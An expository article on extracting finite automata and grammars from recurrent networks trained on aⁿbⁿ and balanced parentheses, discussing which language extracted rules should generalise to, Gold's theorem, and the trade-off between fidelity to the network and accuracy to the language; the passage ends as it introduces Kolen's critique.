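# Learning aⁿbⁿ and balanced parentheses with recurrent networks: what extracted rules should generalise to

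## The two languages, the networks and the training task

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. What it learns is stored in its connection weights, which are hard to read. Rule extraction is the attempt to build a readable symbolic machine or grammar that imitates the trained network. Researchers often test extraction methods on small artificial languages, such as aⁿbⁿ (the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on) and the language of balanced parentheses.

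In the doctoral thesis *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Jacobsson (2006) extracted a machine from each of 100 small networks that handled aⁿbⁿ correctly for every n from 1 to 10. All 100 machines had eleven states. The training data did not include a¹¹b¹¹, which is one step longer than the longest training string, or aababb, which is short but has an a after a b. Should the machines accept these two strings?

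The training strings, which are the first ten members of aⁿbⁿ, do not determine which language the extracted rules should describe. If the target is aⁿbⁿ, the extracted machine should accept a¹¹b¹¹ and reject aababb. If the target is balanced parentheses, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one, the machine should accept both. If the target is only the ten training strings, it should reject both. Another possible goal is to copy the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. Some of Jacobsson's networks made mistakes at n = 11, where they predicted the start of the next string too early. Jacobsson remarked that it is not obvious whether extracted rules should generalise only to longer aⁿbⁿ strings or also to balanced parentheses.

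### Two languages and one counter

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, here a and b. The language aⁿbⁿ contains every string made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Definitions differ on whether n starts at 0, which includes the empty string, or at 1. The balanced-parentheses language, or Dyck-1, contains every string in which all the brackets pair up, each opening bracket a with a later closing bracket b. In ordinary notation, aaabbb is ((())) and aababb is (()()).

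The depth at any point in a string is the number of a's so far minus the number of b's, in other words the number of brackets still open. Here is the depth for the two strings:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaabbb | a | a | a | b | b | b |
| depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| aababb | a | a | b | a | b | b |
| depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Here a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, so the depth rises by one at each a and falls by one at each b. A string is balanced if its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. The string abba ends at zero, but its depth is −1 after the third symbol, which closes a bracket that was never opened. A recogniser therefore has to check the depth after every symbol, not only at the end, and the current depth is all it needs to remember.

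A machine that recognises aⁿbⁿ needs the same number, but it must also store whether a b has already occurred, because the language forbids an a after a b. The string aababb, for example, is balanced but breaks this condition at its fourth symbol. So aⁿbⁿ consists of the balanced strings in which all the a's come first. This extra condition makes its description slightly longer than that of the balanced-parentheses language, even though aⁿbⁿ is the smaller language. Of the five balanced strings with three a's and three b's, only one is in aⁿbⁿ; with ten of each, only one of 16,796 is.

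### Finite automata, stacks and counters

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It begins in a start state, moves to a next state for each symbol it reads, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has at most one possible move for each combination of state and symbol. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its strings.

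Any finite set of strings is regular. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, point out that a DFA with 22 states accepts exactly the eleven strings aⁿbⁿ with n from 0 to 10. Eleven states count the a's read so far, from 0 to 10. Ten more count the b's still needed after the first b, from 9 down to 0. The last is a trap state for input that can no longer lead to acceptance. An automaton that tracks only depth, and not whether a b has occurred, needs eleven states and the trap. It accepts every balanced string that never goes deeper than 10, including aababb. Jacobsson's machines also had eleven states, but they predict symbols instead of accepting strings, and the matching size does not establish that each state represents a depth.

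Neither language is regular when n is unbounded. Suppose a DFA with k states accepted exactly the strings aⁿbⁿ. The k + 1 prefixes a, aa, ..., aᵏ⁺¹ outnumber the states, so two different prefixes, aⁱ and aʲ, must leave the DFA in the same state. Since the DFA accepts aⁱbⁱ, it must also accept aʲbⁱ, which is not in the language because it has unequal numbers of a's and b's. The same argument rules out a DFA for balanced parentheses, with a as the opening parenthesis and b as the closing one, because aⁱbⁱ is balanced and aʲbⁱ is not.

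Both languages are context-free, which means that a grammar can generate them by replacing one symbol at a time without regard to its neighbours. For aⁿbⁿ two rules are enough:

S → ab
S → aSb

Each use of the rule S → aSb adds an a on the left and a b on the right, so the numbers of a's and b's stay equal. A regular grammar must always add new symbols on the same side, so it cannot keep the two counts equal. For balanced parentheses the rules are S → (nothing) and S → aSbS. The extra S at the end lets a new bracket pair open after an earlier one has closed, as in aababb.

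The standard machine for context-free languages is the pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack of unlimited height. To recognise aⁿbⁿ, it pushes a symbol for each a and pops one for each b. When the stack holds only one kind of symbol, its height is the only information in it, so a whole number can replace it. A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more unbounded whole numbers that it can raise, lower and test for zero. One counter is enough for both aⁿbⁿ and balanced parentheses. Two kinds of brackets require a stack, because ([]) and ([)] have the same depth at every point but only the first is properly nested.

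Jacobsson sketched how an extractor might turn a finite automaton into a counter machine. If the extracted machine contains a series of state groups that behave alike and differ only in level, one could replace the series with a single group and a variable L, using L + 1 in place of a push and L − 1 in place of a pop. He was clear that the result would be a hypothesis, since no finite set of observations can include an unlimited count.

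Every physical computer has finite memory and is therefore, strictly speaking, a finite automaton. Wiles and colleagues accept this but argue that a computer has so many states that it is more useful to treat it as an unlimited machine with performance limits. It is harder to say whether a small network should be treated the same way, since it may fail on strings only a few symbols longer than those it was trained on.

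### The networks

The simple recurrent network (SRN), which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, has one hidden layer that receives the current symbol together with a copy of its own previous values. Its update is

hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + c)
yₜ = f(V hₜ + d)

Here hₜ is the hidden state, yₜ is the output, and xₜ encodes the current symbol, for instance as (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b. The matrices W, U and V and the vectors c and d contain the weights that training adjusts. The function f maps each number into a fixed range. A common choice is f(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1.

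Since there are only two symbols, W xₜ takes only two values. A trained network therefore amounts to two fixed maps, which Wiles and colleagues write as F_a and F_b, on the space of hidden states. The string aab takes a starting state h₀ to F_b(F_a(F_a(h₀))). The equations contain no counter or stack, so any record of the depth has to be in the hidden state, which in Jacobsson's networks, with their two hidden units, is a point in a square.

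An LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds memory cells. At each step, a cell's new value is the sum of part of its old value and a new contribution, and learned gates set how much of each to include. A cell can therefore keep a number or increase it in steps without passing it through the squashing function every time, which makes a counter easier to represent.

### Recognition and prediction

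A network can learn a language through either of two tasks. In the recognition task, it receives whole strings labelled as in the language or not, and must accept or reject each new string. In the prediction task, it receives only strings from the language and must predict each symbol from the ones before it.

Formal language theory concerns recognisers. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) object that many researchers test networks on something else, such as prediction, and then draw conclusions about recognition. They instead train networks directly on accept and reject labels. To get rejected strings that are not too easy to classify, they make a few random insertions, deletions or replacements in a string from the language and check that the result falls outside it. For example, two replacements turn aaabbb into aababb,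 which belongs to balanced parentheses but not to aⁿbⁿ. A training set for aⁿbⁿ could include this string with the label "reject", but the check would exclude it from the rejected strings for balanced parentheses. Recognition data can therefore distinguish the two languages if they include strings that belong to only one of them.

A network trained on labelled strings may not learn the rule for all lengths. Butoi and colleagues tested SRNs, LSTMs and transformers (the attention-based architecture behind large language models) on 18 languages. None generalised perfectly to longer strings except on regular languages and one context-free language, Majority, which contains the strings where one symbol outnumbers the other.

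Prediction data contain no rejected strings, and many of their symbols cannot be predicted from the symbols before them. During the a's of an aⁿbⁿ string, the next symbol may be another a or the first b. After the first b, the rest of the string is determined, so the network can predict the remaining n − 1 b's and then the end of the string, or the a that begins the next one. (If the training strings stop at n = 10, a network could also learn that a b must follow ten a's, which is true of the training set but not of aⁿbⁿ.) *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a technical report from the University of California, San Diego, therefore counted a string as correct if the network predicted b after every b but the last, and the end of the string after the last.

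The next symbol is even less predictable in the balanced-parentheses language. At any depth above zero, it can be either a or b. At depth zero, b is impossible, so either a or the end of the string comes next. A good predictor has to give the set of permitted symbols, or their probabilities, because there is usually no single right answer.

Whether the strings are separated also matters. Jacobsson and Wiles and colleagues describe networks that received one long stream of a's and b's with no mark between strings, while some other researchers added an end symbol. In an unmarked stream, an a often follows a b, but always at depth zero, where one string ends and the next begins. The string abab is balanced but not in aⁿbⁿ, and in such a stream it is just ab twice. The shortest balanced string that no sequence of aⁿbⁿ strings can produce is aababb. In it, an a follows a b at depth 1, which a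 network trained on the stream has never encountered.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The share of symbols that a network predicts correctly can be high even when it has not learned the rule behind the strings. Zuidema (1999), in *Rule-learning in recurrent neural networks*, trained an SRN to predict strings of the form 0ⁿ1ⁿ (equivalent to aⁿbⁿ), with lengths from 4 to 26 and a marker between strings. The error fell for about 20,000 strings and then stuck at around 15%, which means that about 85% of predictions were correct. But when Zuidema examined the outputs of a network after 100,000 training strings, he found that it simply repeated the symbol it had just received. Its outputs gave no sign of the coming switch from 0 to 1 and hardly any of the end of the string.

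Repeating the input works because these strings consist of two long runs. By Zuidema's count, only two events in a string are not trivial to predict, the switch in the middle and the end. With an average length of about 14, a network that has learned nothing about counting misses both and has an error of 2/14, or roughly 14%. A network that had learned the language perfectly would still miss the switch, which is unpredictable, and have an error of about 7%, only seven percentage points lower. John Batali had earlier got the error down to about 12% by combining genetic search with ordinary training, which Zuidema judged only slightly better than trivial by the same measure.

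The problem gets worse with longer strings, which are where one would look for evidence that a network has learned to count. On aⁿbⁿ the repeating network makes 2 mistakes in 2n predictions, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/n, compared with 1 − 1/(2n) for a perfect network. That is 90% against 95% at n = 10, and 99% against 99.5% at n = 100, so on long strings the average hardly separates a network that has learned to count from one that has learned to copy. In a later note, *Recurrent network learning AnBn*, Zuidema called average next-symbol prediction "a terrible performance metric" for this task and wrote that the episode left him sceptical for years of papers that reported no other metric.

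A stricter score counts a string as correct only if every predictable symbol in it is right. The repeating network scores zero, since it misses the end of every string. The score can also differ between networks of the same design. In the San Diego report, two networks with two hidden units each were both trained on strings up to n = 11, but one predicted correctly only up to n = 8 and the other up to n = 16.

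Zuidema inferred that an SRN could represent a solution but that the training procedure failed to find one for the full set of strings. When he trained the same kind of network on the single string 00001111, it predicted every symbol within 2,000 to 5,000 presentations. Some of its units worked as counters, one for the 0's and one for the 1's, and the difference between them signalled the end of the string. The inference that the network could represent a solution needs some care, because predicting a single fixed string, even its first 1, requires no general rule. When he added strings one at a time, the network did better than the trivial solution with two strings but never with three.

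### What extraction adds

Rule extraction aims to describe the procedure a network follows, whereas even a strict score measures only how often the network is right. Jacobsson reduces most extraction methods to the same steps. The extractor first divides the continuous space of hidden states into finitely many regions (quantisation) and treats each region as one state. It then runs the network on many inputs and records which regions the hidden state passes through and which outputs result. It builds a machine from this record, and a standard algorithm can shrink that machine to the smallest equivalent one. In Jacobsson's own method, the machine omits any transition that never occurred in the record, and he offers no guarantee for inputs outside the record.

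Languages with known rules are useful for testing such methods because the right answer can be computed easily for a string of any length. If a grammar extracted from a network trained on English rejects a sentence, it may be hard to tell whether the grammar, the network or the sentence is at fault. With aⁿbⁿ, one can measure the extracted machine's fidelity by comparing it with the network, and its accuracy by comparing it with the language. One can also construct separating strings, on which two candidate rules disagree although both fit the training strings. For example, a¹¹b¹¹ separates the finite list from aⁿbⁿ, and aababb separates aⁿbⁿ from balanced parentheses.

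## Which languages fit the same training strings

Jacobsson raised his question about generalisation while explaining why he considers accuracy an ill-defined measure. Accuracy on unseen strings depends on what counts as correct generalisation. He named two options, longer aⁿbⁿ strings and balanced parentheses, but his wording also allows a third language. He requires the brackets to balance "at the end of the string", which, taken literally, would also permit abba.

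Any set of strings that contains the ten training strings fits them perfectly, including "aⁿbⁿ for every n except 11". There are infinitely many such sets, but only a few that someone might seriously defend.

### Six candidates and four test strings

Each of the six languages in this table contains all ten training strings. The columns show which languages also contain each of four strings outside the training set.

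| Language | a¹¹b¹¹ | aababb | abba | aab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten training strings alone | no | no | no | no |
| Any number of a's, then any number of b's | yes | no | no | yes |
| aⁿbⁿ for all n | yes | no | no | no |
| Balanced strings of depth at most 10 | no | yes | no | no |
| All balanced strings | yes | yes | no | no |
| All strings with equally many a's and b's | yes | yes | yes | no |

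No two rows are the same, so the four strings together separate all six languages. Dropping any one of the four would leave two identical rows.

Four of the languages are nested. The ten training strings all belong to aⁿbⁿ, which is contained in the set of balanced strings, which is contained in the set of strings with equally many a's and b's. There are 184,756 strings with ten a's and ten b's, and one in eleven of them is balanced.

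The table assumes that the network receives one string at a time. In a stream without separators, aabbab is the same as aabb followed by ab, so only a re-opening (an a that follows a b while brackets are still open, as in aababb) tests for balanced parentheses. The string aab is also hard to test in a stream, because the next string begins with an a and turns it into the start of a re-opening. One can instead check what the network predicts after aab, where aⁿbⁿ requires a b and balanced parentheses allow either symbol.

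A real network may match none of the six languages. Jacobsson mentions one that predicted eleven b's after twelve a's but was otherwise correct. Only "any a's, then any b's" contains a¹²b¹¹, but it also contains aab and many other strings that such a network would treat as unfinished. Whether extracted rules should preserve a mistake like this depends on their purpose.

### The size of the finite machines

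A finite automaton can recognise three of the six languages exactly. For any a's followed by any b's it needs three states: one for the a's, one for the b's, and a trap for an a that comes too late. With a limit of N in place of 10, the 22 states for the strings aⁿbⁿ become 2N + 2, and the 12 states for balanced strings of limited depth become N + 2. (The smaller figure assumes that the language includes the empty string. Without it the automaton needs one more state, because the start state has to reject and can no longer double as the state for depth zero.)

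Merging pairs of states in the larger machine produces the smaller one. For example, one state means that three a's and no b's have been read, and another means that the b's have begun and three more are needed. Both have depth 3, and bbb completes the string from either. They differ only in whether another a may follow, and no a follows a b in any aⁿbⁿ string.

Jacobsson's extractor merges states on much the same principle. Roughly, it treats two states as equivalent when no recorded input leads from them to different outputs. His record for the aⁿbⁿ networks came from 200 strings of each length from n = 1 to n = 10, so it could not distinguish the state after three a's from the state partway through the b's with three left. If all such pairs merge, eleven states remain, one for each depth from 0 to 10, and all 100 of his extracted machines had eleven states. Jacobsson does not report this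 explanation, which is inferred from his merging rule. It is consistent with his plot of one network's hidden states, in which some that lie far apart belong to the same state of the extracted machine.

A machine merged in this way makes a prediction for aababb. After aab it is in the state for depth 1. The record contains an a from that state, because many training strings begin with aa, so the machine moves to depth 2 and correctly predicts two more b's, although the network had never received an a after aab. Jacobsson designed his method to include only what it observed, but merging alone would extend the rules to balanced strings up to depth 10. Another of his networks learned a stream made of ba, dii and guuu in random order. The three-state machine extracted from it also accepted endless runs of i's and u's, which the stream never contained.

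The merged machine has no transition for the eleventh a in a¹¹b¹¹, since nobody recorded one. The meaning of a missing transition depends on convention. In Jacobsson's machines, it means that the model makes no prediction, though the network would certainly react to the symbol. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, also leave transitions out of their automata, but as shorthand for a move to a state from which no string can be accepted. So the same diagram can mean that a¹¹b¹¹ is outside the language or that its status is unknown.

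### Gold's theorem

A learner that receives only strings from the target language can correct some wrong guesses but not others. If it guesses aⁿbⁿ when the target is balanced parentheses, a string such as aababb will eventually refute the guess. If it guesses balanced parentheses when the target is aⁿbⁿ, no example can refute the guess, because every aⁿbⁿ string is balanced. Researchers who study how children learn to speak call this difficulty the logical problem of language acquisition.

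In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a theorem that many people have confused with this problem. Johnson (2004) separates the two in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* and restates the theorem more simply. The learner receives an endless sequence of strings from the target language, which may repeat strings but must include every string of the language at least once. After each string the learner names a language. It succeeds on a language if, for every such sequence, there is a point after which it always names the right one. It learns a class of languages if it succeeds on every language in the class.

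By the theorem, no learner can learn a class that contains an infinite chain of growing languages, L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ ..., together with their union L∞. For example, let L_N be the strings aⁿbⁿ with n from 1 to N. Then L₁₀ is the familiar training set, and L∞ is aⁿbⁿ for all n.

To see why, suppose some learner could learn all of these languages. If it is shown only ab, over and over, it must eventually output L₁, because this is a legitimate sequence for L₁. If the sequence then alternates ab and aabb, the learner must eventually output L₂, because every string so far also belongs to L₂. Next, aaabbb is added until the learner outputs L₃, and the process continues in the same way. If the learner never outputs the current L_N, the sequence repeats the strings of L_N forever, and the learner fails on L_N. If it always reaches the current L_N, the whole sequence includes every string aⁿbⁿ and is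 therefore legitimate for L∞, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often and never settles on L∞. Either way, it fails to learn some language in the class.

So no general procedure can both find the cut-off whenever the language has one and recover aⁿbⁿ when there is none. The same proof works for balanced parentheses if L_N is the set of balanced strings of depth at most N.

The theorem does not show that aⁿbⁿ is unlearnable because, as Johnson points out, it applies only to classes of languages. Any single language is trivially learnable in Gold's sense, since a learner that always answers with that language is right. Johnson also corrects the neuroscientist Terrence Deacon, who had attributed the difficulty to the layered structure of sentences. The difficulty depends on how the languages in a class overlap, and the proof makes no use of their internal structure. Even an infinite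 class is easy to learn if no two of its languages share a string.

Built-in preferences do not help either, because the theorem covers every learner. A learner that prefers simple rules and switches from a list to aⁿbⁿ once the list becomes long enough will be wrong whenever the language really is a list of that length.

Gold's theorem does not apply to the six candidates alone, because there are too few of them. A learner could order them so that each language comes before any larger one that contains it, and always choose the first that fits the examples so far. It would settle on the right language if the examples eventually included every string of that language. Gold requires such a sequence, but a fixed training set may leave strings out. If the ten training strings were repeated forever, they would include every string of only one candidate, the ten-string list, so the learner would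 choose the list and never change its answer.

### Labels, probabilities and a smaller set of options

Negative examples, such as aababb with the label "reject", can refute a guess that is too large. With labels for all strings, a learner can work through a list of possible languages and name the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong language on the list differs from the target on some string, whose label eventually rules that language out. This works even for the chain in Gold's proof. Labels for the four strings in the table are enough to distinguish the six candidates.

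A finite set of labels can't determine the language. An "accept" for a¹¹b¹¹ rules out the ten-string list, but not a list that ends at a¹¹b¹¹ or a¹²b¹².

When strings are sampled at random, the absence of one kind of string can be evidence that the language excludes it. If just 1% of the source's strings contained a re-opening, the chance of seeing none in a sample of 2,000, as many as in Jacobsson's extraction record, would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. A learner that saw none could therefore reasonably conclude that re-openings are not part of the language.

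But the same reasoning applies to length. Jacobsson's record contained 200 strings for each n from 1 to 10 and none for n = 11. A learner that treated these strings as a random sample would conclude, with similar confidence, that the language stops at n = 10. Missing strings are informative only if we know something about how the sample was chosen, and here the experimenter had fixed the number of strings for each n in advance.

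Another remedy is to restrict the languages the learner may consider. If finite lists and depth limits are excluded, the learner can decide between aⁿbⁿ and balanced parentheses from positive examples. It names aⁿbⁿ until it sees a string with an opening symbol after a closing one, then switches to balanced parentheses. Yellin and Weiss use a similar restriction for rule extraction. They extract a series of growing finite automata from a network and assume that it begins an infinite series, in which an unknown rule generates each automaton from the one before. They state that they cannot generalise from a finite series without an assumption about how it continues.

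In Yellin and Weiss's example for aⁿbⁿ, the first automaton accepts only ab. A rule then repeatedly inserts another ab between the a and the b, so that the i-th automaton accepts aʲbʲ for every j from 1 to i. The languages of these automata form the same chain as in the proof of Gold's theorem. Yellin and Weiss take the union of these languages as the language learned, so they rule out a cut-off on n before looking at the network. The choice between aⁿbⁿ and balanced parentheses still depends on the extracted automata. If these contain loops that let a new pair of brackets open after an earlier one has closed, the method can arrive at a bracket language.

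### Arguments for and against each candidate

Caution doesn't justify a rule that accepts only the ten training strings, because those strings support rejecting a¹¹b¹¹ no better than accepting it. A rule that claimed no more than the evidence supports would return "unknown" for a¹¹b¹¹, as with Jacobsson's missing transitions. An extractor also has more evidence than the training strings, because it can examine the network. Some of Jacobsson's networks handled longer strings perfectly, and a list that ends at n = 10 would misdescribe them.

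"Any a's, then any b's" has the smallest automaton of the three finite candidates. It captures a pattern visible in neighbouring symbols, which is that a b never comes directly before an a inside a training string. A learner that can use only such local patterns can get no further than this language, which comes close to describing the network that Zuidema found to be merely repeating its input. But a network that predicts the ends of the strings correctly must use more than local patterns, because it needs some record of the number of a's. The training strings are also evidence against this candidate. If the numbers of a's and b's had been drawn independently from 1 to 10, the chance that they would match in all ten strings would be one in ten billion. In a stream without separators, the candidate excludes nothing, because one can cut any sequence of a's and b's into pieces of this form.

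The aⁿbⁿ training strings all obey both the limit of 10 and the order of the a's and b's. The argument is that a good rule should drop the limit, which is an accident because every experiment has to stop somewhere, but keep the order, which is part of the pattern. Most people would probably continue the series ab, aabb, aaabbb this way. Someone who knows the experiment can tell that the researcher stopped at 10 for convenience and left out aababb on purpose. The network did not have that knowledge, so the distinction needs support from either the researcher's intentions or the way the network processes longer strings.

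The language "equally many a's and b's" also ignores the order of the symbols. It requires only a count that goes up for one symbol, goes down for the other, and ends at zero. Networks can apparently learn something similar, since Butoi and colleagues trained networks that learned Majority, which also depends on comparing two totals. But a string such as abba needs a count below zero, which the training strings never produce, and no b arrives at depth zero in the stream either. The network's response to such a b is therefore a by-product of training on other inputs, and even a network that counts perfectly from 0 to 10 may have no usable state for −1.

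The case for balanced strings of depth at most 10 starts from Yellin and Weiss's observation that a recurrent network with fixed numerical precision can only learn strings up to a fixed depth. The training strings reach depth 10, so if the network tracks only depth, its language would be the balanced strings down to that level. However, limited precision implies only that there is some limit, and it need not match the longest training string. In the San Diego report, one network fell short of its longest training string and another went beyond it. A depth limit is also compatible with a language that has no re-openings, so limited precision is no reason to accept aababb.

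Yellin and Weiss accept that networks have such a limit, but they do not want it in the grammar. They look for rules that extend what the network has learned to strings of any depth, partly because such a grammar could then correct the network where its predictions get worse. This is a reason to prefer the language of all balanced strings to the language of those with depth at most 10, and to prefer aⁿbⁿ to a finite list of strings.

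Getting from there to all balanced strings requires the further premise that the hidden state records only the depth. The depth after aab is 1, the same as after a single a. If the hidden state is also the same, the network has to treat whatever follows in the same way. It would then process the last three symbols of aababb exactly as it processes the last three symbols of aabb, which is a training string, so it would handle re-openings without having trained on one.

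This premise is false for a simple recurrent network that has learned aⁿbⁿ well, because its hidden states after a and after aab must differ. After a, the next symbol may be a or b, but after aab it must be b. A good predictor therefore gives different outputs in the two cases, and the output depends only on the hidden state. The network might still respond to another a in much the same way from either state, and go on to count correctly. Training on aⁿbⁿ doesn't ensure this, because no training string has an a after aab, so two networks with perfect scores on the training strings can respond to it differently.

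## Whether rules should describe the network or the language

If two networks with perfect training scores respond differently to aababb, rules that correctly describe one are wrong about the other. Anyone extracting rules therefore has to decide whether it matters more to describe the network or the language it should have learned.

### Two scores on the same strings

Let T be a finite set of test strings. For rules that accept or reject strings, the two scores are

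fidelity = share of T on which the rules give the same answer as the network
accuracy = share of T on which the rules give the correct answer for the language

Accuracy is about generalisation, so T should lie outside the training set. The network has an accuracy of its own on T, and a simple relation connects all three numbers. Suppose the rules correct the network on a share c of the strings and make a new mistake on a share e. Since there are only two possible answers, every disagreement is one or the other. So

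fidelity = 1 − c − e
accuracy of the rules = accuracy of the network + c − e

Removing new mistakes (lowering e) improves both scores. Correcting more of the network's mistakes (raising c) improves accuracy and lowers fidelity by the same amount. If the network makes no mistakes on T, c is zero and the two scores are equal. That may be why researchers paid little attention to the difference. Jacobsson found no study that tested fidelity separately from accuracy, and he noted that most studies used successful networks, for which the two hardly differ.

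Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, named this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and proposed resolving it by separating two activities. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the network is only a means of getting good rules, so fidelity should not count in judging them. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the aim is to understand the network, so accuracy should not count. By the equations above, the two aims conflict only on strings the network gets wrong.

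Both scores depend heavily on the choice of T, so a fidelity figure means little without its test set. There are 1,048,576 strings of length 20 over a and b, and only one of them is in aⁿbⁿ. If T contains all these strings, a rule that rejects everything has an accuracy of 99.9999%. A network that had learned balanced parentheses perfectly would disagree with the rule aⁿbⁿ on 16,795 of them. The rule would therefore have a fidelity of 98.4%, even though it rejects every balanced string in which an a follows a b.

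### A network that predicts one b too few

Jacobsson could sometimes tell from an extracted machine exactly where a network went wrong on longer strings. One network, for example, predicted eleven b's after twelve a's. Suppose that T consists of the strings aⁿbⁿ with n from 11 to 20, and that this network is right on all of them except n = 12. A rule's answer is the number of b's it predicts, and a missing prediction counts as a disagreement. The table compares four sets of rules that all fit both the network and the language up to n = 10.

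| Rules | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| n b's after n a's, always | 90% | 100% |
| The same, except eleven b's after twelve a's | 100% | 90% |
| A count that stops at 11, so eleven b's after any longer run of a's | 20% | 10% |
| No prediction after the eleventh a | 0% | 0% |

The first rule corrects the network's error and the second reproduces it. No rule can score 100% on both measures, because the network's answer at n = 12 differs from the correct answer for the language.

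If the tests had stopped at n = 12, the second and third rules would have had identical scores. Both reproduce the error, but the second describes it as isolated, while the third describes a counter reaching its limit. Testing a¹³b¹³ would distinguish them. So a rule can reproduce an observed error without correctly describing the fault behind it.

The zeros in the last row result from counting unanswered strings as wrong. A machine that lacks a transition needed for a¹²b¹² leaves the string unclassified rather than misclassifying it. One could leave unanswered strings out of the score, but a machine could then reach 100% by answering only the easy ones, so one should also report how many strings it answered.

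### Four reasons for extracting rules

Jacobsson lists four possible goals of extraction. The first is to learn about the domain, meaning whatever produced the training strings. The network is then only a tool for finding a pattern in the data, and its mistakes don't matter. Someone who wants to know the grammar behind ab, aabb and aaabbb would want the rules to require twelve b's after twelve a's, so accuracy is the right measure.

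The second goal is to explain the network, which calls for fidelity, so the rules should include the error at n = 12. They should also be readable, and Jacobsson accepts that comprehensibility may sometimes matter more than either score. "Add one for each a and subtract one for each b" is easier to understand than a list of states, so an explanation might begin with that rule and then give the exception.

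The third is to verify the network against some requirement, perhaps before using it where errors are dangerous. Suppose the network must never predict the start of a new string while brackets are open. This network violates that requirement after a¹²b¹¹, when one bracket is still open. An accurate set of rules satisfies the requirement, so a tester who checked those rules would pass a faulty network. The tester instead needs rules that are faithful to the network, and can then compare them with the language to find the network's errors. Even a high average fidelity is not enough, because the few strings on which the rules and the network disagree may be the ones on which the network fails.

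The fourth goal is to improve networks by finding their errors, and Jacobsson again considers fidelity more important. He suggests extracting a "grammar of mistakes", a machine whose output indicates only whether the network is right or wrong at each step, or which wrong symbol it has predicted. Researchers could use this machine to choose further training strings. It is difficult to extract directly because his extractor assumes that the meaning of an output depends on the output alone, but predicting an a is correct after a¹²b¹² and wrong after a¹²b¹¹. His workaround is to extract a machine in the ordinary way, run it on the strings, and record where it errs.

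Jacobsson designed his extractor for fidelity. He compares a method that maximises accuracy on a faulty network to a medical instrument that describes a sick patient as completely healthy, from which a doctor would learn little. Fidelity also makes sense when the network has no language to learn, so accuracy can't be measured. Jacobsson extracted a 19-state machine from an untrained network with 1,000 hidden units and random weights. On the recorded inputs, the machine perfectly reproduced whether the network's output rose, fell or stayed the same.

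### Extracted machines that beat their networks

Most early work had the opposite priority. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks for each of five training-set sizes, on strings labelled by a randomly generated ten-state DFA. Their extractor divides the range of every hidden unit into q equal intervals, and different values of q can give different automata from the same network. Several of these may classify the whole training set correctly, so one has to choose among them.

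Their rule is to increase q from 2 and keep the first automaton consistent with the training set. In their experiments, this was also the smallest consistent automaton. The rule uses no test strings and, apart from the extraction itself, does not compare the automaton with the network. In one example, the automata for q = 3, 6 and 8 were all consistent, and the smallest was the same DFA that had generated the training strings.

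The table gives the average error rates of the networks and the selected automata on two test sets, one with all strings of length 1 to 15 and one with 1,000 random strings of length 1,000.

| Training strings | Network, short strings | Automaton, short strings | Network, long strings | Automaton, long strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.68% | 0.92% |
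| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% |
| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 60.24% | 41.70% |

Omlin and Giles write that the smallest consistent automaton always outperformed the network. Their averages support this in every row except the one for short strings after 100 training strings, where the two are nearly equal. The automaton's advantage was clearest for well-trained networks on long strings. They attribute this to the network's internal states becoming less stable as a string gets longer. An automaton cannot drift in this way because it is always in exactly one of its states.

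They did not report fidelity, but it can be bounded from the error rates. After 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified 4.59% of the long strings and the automata 0.02%. If the two averages cover the same networks, the automata disagreed with them on 4.57% to 4.61% of these strings, so fidelity was about 95.4%. In almost all of these disagreements, the automaton was right and the network was wrong. After 300 training strings, fidelity was at most 86.5%.

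This is a success if the rules are meant to describe the language, because extraction recovered the right structure from networks that had learned it but carried it out imperfectly. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995) studied how this happens. Regions of hidden-state space in their networks behave at first like the states of the correct machine, but can gradually stop doing so as the same symbol is repeated. An extractor that works from short strings can therefore find a correct machine in a network that fails on long ones.

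For someone who intends to use the network itself, the same result hides a fault. The extracted automaton has an error of 0.02%, but the network misclassifies nearly one long string in twenty. A tester would need to know about this instability, which the automaton does not reproduce.

An extracted automaton can also only be said to correct a network if the target language is known. Omlin and Giles knew it, because they had generated the language from a DFA. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, object to treating an extracted automaton as superior to its network. They trained networks with two hidden units on seven small sets of strings for which a researcher had earlier found minimal automata, and some of the networks appeared to learn languages that no finite automaton can recognise. Such a network generalises differently from the minimal automaton for the same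 strings, and unless someone specifies the target, there is no reason to count the automaton's answers as right and the network's as wrong. Similarly, if a network trained on ab, aabb and aaabbb accepts aababb, whether that is an error depends on whether the target is aⁿbⁿ or balanced parentheses.

### Kolen's "fool's gold"

Judging an extracted machine by its fidelity assumes that it can describe the network at all. Kolen argues in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that a finite machine may instead reflect how the researcher divided up a continuous system.

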